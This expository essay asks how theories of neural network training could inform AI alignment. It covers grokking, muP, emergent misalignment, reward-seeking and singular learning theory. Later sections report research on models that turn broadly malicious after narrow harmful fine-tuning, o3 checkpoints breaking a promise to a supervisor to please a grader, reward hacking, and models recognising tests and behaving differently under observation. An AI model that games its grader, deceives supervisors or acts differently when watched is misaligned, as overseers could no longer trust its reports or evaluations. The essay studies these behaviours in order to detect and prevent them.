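Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li's team had no held-out examples and that the fine-tuning may have affected the results. To get closer to the original set-up, they trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. In one pair, Raymond is selling either "this sketch" or "this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The researchers searched the training text for the short phrase that contains the difference. Pairs whose phrase appeared there formed the training set, and the rest formed the test set.

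The 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases first in five of the six grammatical constructions that suited the method. The other phrases lagged by 100 to 900 steps in runs of 2,000. When Muckatira and colleagues randomly reassigned the pairs to the two groups 1,000 times, lags as long as the real ones were rare. They also found that a continuous score, the log ratio of the two sentences' probabilities, generally rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy, so the improvement was not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

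This resembles grokking in the order of events but hardly in the length of the delay. In the original division experiment, generalising took about a thousand times as long as fitting the training set. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue and acknowledge the difference.

It is also unclear whether seeing a phrase caused the head start. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to consist of common words, and a model probably learns the grammar of common words sooner. Random reassignment controls for the size of the groups but not for how common their words are. Deleting a random selection of phrases from the text before training would distinguish between the two explanations.

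### Learning mechanics and its critics

The broad theories that Jeffares and van der Schaar want may already be forming. Simon and colleagues argue that one is, and call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict totals and averages, such as the loss, and ignore most individual weights. They list seven things it should be:

- fundamental, so that its assumptions eventually follow from the rules of training
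- mathematical
- predictive, with claims that simple experiments can check
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture
- intuitive
- useful to engineers and to people working on AI safety
- humble about where it stops working

One of their examples shows what a law of this kind looks like. Suppose that the loss along some direction is h·w²/2, where h measures how sharply it curves. The slope is h·w, so a step of gradient descent gives

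w ← w − η·h·w = (1 − ηh)·w

If h is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. When researchers train a network on all its examples at every step, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there without training blowing up. That value is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 at 0.02. The same pattern holds for several kinds of network.

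It also illustrates the sceptics' main complaint, that the field mostly accounts for results people already had. Researchers saw the plateau first and explained it afterwards. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably use a model's data and design to predict how steeply its loss will fall with size. Sceptics add that the theory has had little influence on how companies train language models and doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave identifying the algorithm to interpretability research, but reply that theories of small parts of the process already help, for instance in designing better training methods.

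Simon and colleagues' demand for humility makes it harder to use toy puzzles as tests. They expect learning mechanics to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, and modular arithmetic may be one of them. If the theory fails there, its supporters can say that the case lies outside its range. This reply is fair only if they stated the range beforehand.

### Settings that carry over from small models

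Even sceptics usually make an exception for one result about hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Trying many learning rates on a model with billions of weights is too expensive, and the best rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. When Yang, Hu and colleagues widened an image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. Their paper *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a scheme that prevents this shift, called maximal update parametrisation, or muP.

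A very small network shows how it works. It multiplies an input of 1 by each of n weights u, multiplies each result by its own weight v, and adds everything up:

output = u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + … + uₙ·vₙ

Under the standard scheme, each u starts with a typical size of 1 and each v with a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the first output near 1 at any width. With a learning rate of 1, a step of gradient descent adds θ·v to each u and θ·u to each v, where θ depends on the error. Leaving out a small term, the output changes by

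θ·(sum of all u²) + θ·(sum of all v²)

The first sum is about n and the second about 1. If θ is 0.1, the output changes by about 10 at width 100 and about 1,000 at width 10,000, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be far too large for a wide one.

Dividing the learning rate by n steadies the output, but the weights u then hardly move, so a wide network trains lazily and does not learn new features. MuP instead starts each v at a typical size of 1/n and gives the layers different learning rates, n for u and 1/n for v. The output then changes by about 2θ at any width, and each u by about θ.

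| Scheme | Change in output, width 100 | Change in output, width 10,000 | Change in a typical u, width 100 | Change in a typical u, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| MuP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a step has the same effect at every width, the best learning rate for a small model should also be the best for a large one. Yang and colleagues found that the best rate stayed nearly constant as they widened both the image network and transformers. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as pretraining. This comparison is loose, because the two models may have differed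 in other ways. The nearly constant learning rate is better evidence, because the theory predicts it.

Yang and colleagues also stated the method's limits. It doesn't cover weight decay, dropout, or a change of data or task, and their only support for transferring settings across depth was experiments on transformers. Someone studying grokking, which usually depends on weight decay, therefore can't rely on muP to transfer all the relevant settings to a larger network.

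Sceptics point out that one can derive these rules from a toy network, without the heavy mathematics of the original theory. That is a reason to give the field less credit, but it hardly counts against the explanation. The calculation fits on half a page and still helps after a 170-fold increase in model size, and the literature on grokking has no equivalent.

A more serious doubt is whether muP works for the reason given. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, report that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model. (The calculation above covers only the first step.) After that, weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths. They conclude that muP acts mainly as a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate starts low and rises, and that engineers could largely replace it with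 a modified warm-up. MuP may therefore pass the test of use at scale even though its explanation covers only the beginning of training. This doesn't affect engineers who only copy the recipe, but those who rely on the explanation and change the weight decay might find that the best learning rate no longer carries over.

### How to move a toy explanation to a large model

Nobody has put an explanation of grokking through a comparable test in language models. A researcher could test in four steps whether circuit efficiency, the theory that predicted ungrokking, carries over to language models.

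1. **Choose a quantity that means the same in both models.** The weight norm is a poor choice, because layer normalisation weakens its effect even in small transformers. The critical dataset size is better, since anyone can count examples.
2. **Create a real split.** Invent a rule of grammar, for example that made-up nouns take one plural ending if they start with a vowel and another if they don't. Add a random half of the nouns to the pretraining text with their plurals, and keep the plurals of the other half for testing. The model can't have met the rule elsewhere, and because chance decides which nouns it sees, neither half is easier.
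3. **Choose the sizes and the checkpoints.** Train several seeds at 10, 30, 100 and 300 million parameters, and hold back 1 and 3 billion for the test. Set the learning rates by a fixed rule such as muP, or a trend with size may only reflect worse tuning. The checkpoints must be close enough together to catch the delay. If it halves at each size, from 800 steps to 100, it should be about 50 steps at 1 billion parameters and 25 at 3 billion. A researcher who saves the model every 100 steps could miss both.
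4. **Write down the forecast, and what would refute it, before training the large models.** Measure the critical number of nouns in the small models and extrapolate. If training then continues with fewer nouns than that and otherwise similar text, the large model should lose the rule but still know the plurals it keeps seeing. The transfer fails if the model goes on applying the rule however few nouns remain, or if the critical number shifts with the strength of weight decay by more than it varies between seeds.

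The absence of a delay alone would not refute the transfer. Song and Ye's formulas, for example, imply that no network size produces consistent grokking on large enough arithmetic tables. A large model that never groks may fit the explanation, so the forecast has to include the size at which the delay should vanish. If the forecast fails, circuit efficiency may still be the right account of modular arithmetic, but nobody could cite it as a reason to expect anything of a language model.

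## Ask whether it answers a question that alignment needs answered

Even if circuit efficiency correctly forecast how many made-up nouns a language model needs before it learns their plurals, a developer would still not know whether the model will lie to its users. People who work on alignment mostly want answers to four other questions:

1. Several behaviours fit the training data equally well. Which one will the model adopt?
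2. When will an unwanted trait appear?
3. Which change to training would prevent it?
4. How would anyone notice that the model has it?

An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. A developer who knows when a trait will appear can look for it at the right moment but may not know what to change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, applies a similar standard to vocabulary, judging the language we use to describe language models by how much it helps people understand, predict and align them. By that standard, even Betley's preferred term, "cognitive patterns", is relabelling until somebody uses it to predict or change what a model does.

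### Several ways to generalise

Research on grokking contrasts memorising with generalising, and only generalising fills the gaps in an arithmetic table correctly. In alignment, the candidate behaviours usually all generalise, but in different ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. An agent meant to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, and a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Neither had simply memorised its training set, and more test examples of the same kind as the training data would not have exposed the mistake.

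A theory of why networks stop memorising therefore leaves the first question open. It may even mislead us, because the general solution in grokking is the one we want, and that need not be true in alignment. For example, "please whoever is marking" is a more general rule than "write correct code", since it applies to every marked task.

Shikhar Murty and colleagues came closer to the alignment question in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). One of their tasks was turning statements into questions. To turn "the dog will bark" into "will the dog bark?", a network could move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it could move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work on simple sentences, but on "the dog that can swim will bark" the first rule wrongly produces "can the dog that swim will bark?" The training examples fitted both rules. Some networks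 adopted the main-clause rule only after training long past the point where they had mastered sentences like those in the training set. Networks of intermediate depth did best. The researchers could identify the best depth by measuring how tree-like a network's internal computation was, but not by measuring its weight norm.

This puzzle has the form that alignment needs, because two rules both carry over to new sentences and a test can separate them. But linguists knew both rules in advance and could write sentences to distinguish them, whereas the developer of a language model seldom has a list of the candidate rules. Brown and Young (2026) study a broader version of the question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, observed which goals the agents pursued in over 250 unfamiliar environments,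 and identified salient features as one cause of the results.

### Help for safety and for capabilities

In an appendix to their paper on grokking and double descent, Davies and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge about a system. A system is transparent if people can find out what process led to a particular output. It is well understood if people have a broader theory of why it works and how it changes with training time, model size or data. Davies and colleagues call the search for such a theory the science of deep learning, and give two examples of how it could help with safety. A developer who wants a system that can perform an engineering feat but cannot model human beings would need to know which abilities training will produce. A developer who trains a system to win its operator's short-term approval would want to know beforehand whether it will start deceiving the operator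 once it is able to.

They also call the risk of speeding up dangerous capabilities a major drawback. MuP is an example, since the same calculation that makes large models more predictable also reduces the compute needed to tune them. They tentatively argue that people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but that building it safely is harder and probably requires a better theory. If so, a better theory would help safety more than capabilities.

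Davies and colleagues call this argument speculative. It is also incomplete, because even if capabilities researchers can manage without a theory, having one could still speed up their progress by years and leave less time for safety work. The balance between helping safety and speeding up capabilities probably differs from one explanation to another. For example, a way to choose learning rates helps anyone who trains a model, while a way to tell an honest model from one that only appears honest mainly helps people who want an honest one.

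### Harmful training that spreads

Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Betley and others called the misalignment "emergent" only because it surprised them, but the underlying puzzle is a clear case of the first question. Training on bad medical advice often produces a model that gives bad advice about everything, even though a model that gives bad advice only about medicine would fit the training data equally well.

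Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues explained this by arguing that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. To compare the two, they trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, which required an extra penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient in that it reached a lower loss on the harmful examples for the same size of change to the weights. It was more stable in that its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to those changes. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

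This does well on the fourth and fifth checks, because the measurements do not use the broad misbehaviour they are meant to explain, and removing the penalty is an intervention. The efficiency measure also closely resembles the one used to predict ungrokking. But the researchers could compare the two models only after both were trained, so the method cannot yet be used to predict what effect a new dataset will have.

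A small linear model suggests why the narrow solution costs more. Describe each question by two numbers, the first of which is always 1, while the second is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Fine-tuning gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum determines how harmful the answer is. Suppose that the training data demand a harm of 2 on medical questions. Keeping the harm to medicine takes weights of 0 and 2, which have a norm of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit the medical data just as well with a norm of only 1.41, but they also produce a harm of 1 on every other question. More generally, if the training questions have features x₀ and demand a harm of c, the change with the smallest norm produces a harm of

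c·(x·x₀) / (x₀·x₀)

on a question with features x. Among questions whose features have the same overall size, those most similar to the training data get the most harmful answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found such a pattern in real language models. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts from real users, and measured how far each of the 822 was from the average training prompt. After training, another language model scored the model's answers to these prompts from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73. It averaged only −0.07 in the same models before the harmful training, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that invite evil answers.

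The figure looks more precise than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out most of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. The scoring is also rough, since the automatic scores correlated with human ones at about 0.6. In three of the four datasets, all except insecure code, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

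Li and colleagues present their result as an alternative to explanations based on a general direction of misalignment or an evil persona. In the linear model, however, the pattern they found follows from the preference for small changes that Turner and Soligo's team measured. So the two accounts may describe parts of the same cause, although fine-tuning a language model changes far more than one layer of weights.

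Li and colleagues' other experiments are stronger evidence against rival explanations. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets represent misalignment along nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions). Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the direction they had found in the insecure-code model made the medical model more misaligned. Rewriting a dataset from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing its content reduced the rate of misalignment by about half on average. A developer who had confirmed the shared direction only on advice would have relied on a safeguard that could increase misalignment.

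OpenAI researchers gave a different account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for features (recurring patterns of activity) that became stronger in GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. One was associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening this feature made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour, so the evidence for their account is stronger than a correlation. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

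That remedy answers part of the third question, but it gives the persona account little extra support, because a little harmless training should also reverse the harm if it comes from a small general change to the weights. Suppressing the feature is a better test because it acts directly on the supposed cause. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to play an evil character, and found that distance from the training data made a difference only in the fine-tuned models. This is evidence against a complete switch of character. The fine-tuned models could still have a persona that some prompts bring out more strongly than others, and measuring whether the persona feature also weakens with distance would test this.

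### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, such as cheating on a test of the code, is narrower, and a model can learn one such trick without representing its grader at all.

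Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The remedy is to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then counted how often each copy used double quotation marks and calculated

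gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers them) − logit(rate if the leadership prefers them)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale keeps a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent from hiding a difference.

The documents need two opposing authorities because, in a simpler version that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that was trying to please its users could then look like a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues tested the revised method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

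They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership. This is a valuable control, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have become more responsive to all of them.

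In a more worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The last column below gives the formula's result for the reported rates.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
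|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty, while the grader did not, made almost no difference.

Judged by the fifth check, this is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what these models do. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produced the sensitivity, since the checkpoints come from one run in which many things changed together. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and found none that accounted for the trend. They also compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained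 to cheat on tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary model to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. One small replication cannot show which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

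### Predicting which traits will spread

A measurement of reward-seeking helps with the fourth question. The second and third need an account of why training makes a trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow one from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

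change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The flattering share rises to 60 per cent, and the covariance is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is the Price equation, without a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training.

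Soubki and colleagues tested it on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint from a user, and the grader rewarded only correct answers, whatever the hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the tests. The equation closely tracked this change.

The formula had to hold because it follows from the definition of an average, so any failure would have come from the sampling. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the Price equation as an accounting correspondence, not an independent law of how a system evolves. Calculating ω also requires the probabilities after the training step, when the trait has already changed. The equation alone therefore fails the fourth check and doesn't meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation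 include a law.

The useful prediction comes from adding a claim about what determines ω. If training favours outputs with higher rewards, a trait should spread when it already tends to accompany high rewards. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they controlled the correlation between a trait and answer quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, although the trait was not part of the reward. A developer could measure such correlations before training. In the experiment with hints, a user who was right half the time was a better guide than guessing among four options, so it is unsurprising that following the user led to higher rewards. It is also debatable whether trusting a source that has often been right counts as sycophancy.

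Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called trait selection decomposition. It is meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, and to quantify arguments that people have mostly made in words.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, a network can earn reward by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to the task. Whichever method currently earns more becomes more common, and both improve with practice until they work equally well. In the simplest version, the log-odds that the network reasons about the grader rise at a rate proportional to how much more reward this earns than the specific skill. If the network starts out reasoning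 about the grader once in 1,000 attempts, the log-odds are −6.9. Suppose, with invented figures, that they rise by 4 before the specific skill catches up. They reach −2.9, which means the network reasons about the grader in 5 per cent of its attempts. If practice in other environments doubles the rise to 8, the share is 75 per cent.

The result depends on two uncertain assumptions, that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and that it transfers to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. One reader also objected that reward-seeking is not the only thing that transfers, because arithmetic is useful in many environments too. Varied training might therefore favour honest general competence over reward-seeking, and we can't tell from the model which of the two it would favour.

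Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified their framework in several training pipelines, which tests whether their decomposition accounts for changes in a trait. To test the hypothesis about variety, someone has to change the variety and hold the computation fixed. *Physics of RL* had no experiments, but it proposes suitable ones. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader increases reward, and fine-tune a model to do it occasionally. They would then train copies of the model on different numbers of environments. If the prediction is right, copies trained on more environments should need a lower starting rate of this reasoning for reward-seeking to take over. Such a result would also answer the third question, though awkwardly for developers, who vary training because it makes models more capable.

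### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats training as a series of phase changes between kinds of solution. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how much room there is around a solution for other weights that are nearly as good. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to

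ε^λ

as ε gets smaller. If the loss depends on a single weight as w², the weights within ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. In an ordinary regression, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is usually much lower, because many changes to the weights make little difference to the output.

Suppose that a learner starts with a spread of possible weights and updates it by the rules of probability as examples come in. With n examples, it will favour the region of weights with the lowest value of

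n·L + λ·ln n

where L is the average training loss in the region. Suppose, with invented figures, that one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a λ that is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the extra complexity costs about 35, so the simpler solution wins. With 10,000, the figures are 100 and 46, and the more accurate one wins. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples.

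To estimate λ in a real network, researchers sample weights near the trained solution, measure how much the loss rises on average, and multiply that rise by n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. If the loss rises by 0.05 with 10,000 examples, the estimate is about 54.

The theory has made some predictions that could have failed. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a very small network that had to fit several features into two dimensions. They found solutions shaped like regular polygons, and used the theory to work out how the kind of learner just described would move from one to another as the amount of data grew. Gradient descent, which follows different rules, passed through the same polygons, generally from high loss and low λ to low loss and higher λ. In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that first learned a general method for a family of regression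 problems, then replaced it with one specialised to the problems in their training set. The theory can explain this if the general method is simpler but slightly less accurate, and their estimates of λ fitted that explanation.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues also used λ to divide the training of a small language model into stages, which corresponded to changes in what the model could do. This is closer to describing the changes after they happened. A further difficulty in using the theory to answer the second question is that n counts examples, not training steps. For networks trained by gradient descent, the formula suggests which solution the network should end up with, but not how long the change will take.

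The formula may be most useful for alignment when applied to pairs of solutions like Turner and Soligo's. Their stability test, which adds noise and watches the loss, resembles how researchers estimate λ, so finding a lower λ for the general solution would add little by itself. The formula could add more if a researcher mixed harmless answers on other subjects into the medical data. The general solution would then fit the mixture worse than the narrow one, and the difference in λ would imply how many examples it takes before the narrow one is favored. If that prediction held for a new dataset, the theory would have answered the first question and part of the third.

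### The case for tests and tools

Many people in AI safety would rather work on reliable tests and safeguards than on explanations. Their best argument is that a good test works even if nobody understands what it tests. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. A developer deciding this month whether to release a model cannot wait for a theory of deep learning, and a wrong theory may be worse than none if people skip a test because of it. The research on emergent misalignment supports this view in part. Retraining on harmless examples works whether the cause is a persona or an efficient change to the weights, and a developer can confirm that it worked by questioning the model again.

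Tools that look inside a model can also work without a theory of training. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. It detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

But a drug trial is reliable because aspirin acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues publish transcripts, chosen for effect, in which models recognise a question about graders as a test. One model chooses what users prefer because it expects graders to reward that choice. A reward-seeking model and an honest one can then get the same high score, and more questions of the same kind will not separate them. The test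 that did separate such models was built on the hypothesis that only the reward-seeking one should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

That hypothesis is a modest explanation. It specifies a cause and what would happen if the cause were different, as Woodward requires, but it includes no theory of how networks learn. So the advocates of testing are right that safety can progress without a general theory, though their tests still depend on having the right idea of what might be wrong.

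The two sides disagree mainly about whether dangerous traits will show up in tests before they do serious harm. If they will, developers can find each one and train it away, and explanations mostly save time. If a model might hide a trait until it is too late to retrain it, the developer has to prevent the trait without having seen it, and can work out how only from an account of what training selects for.
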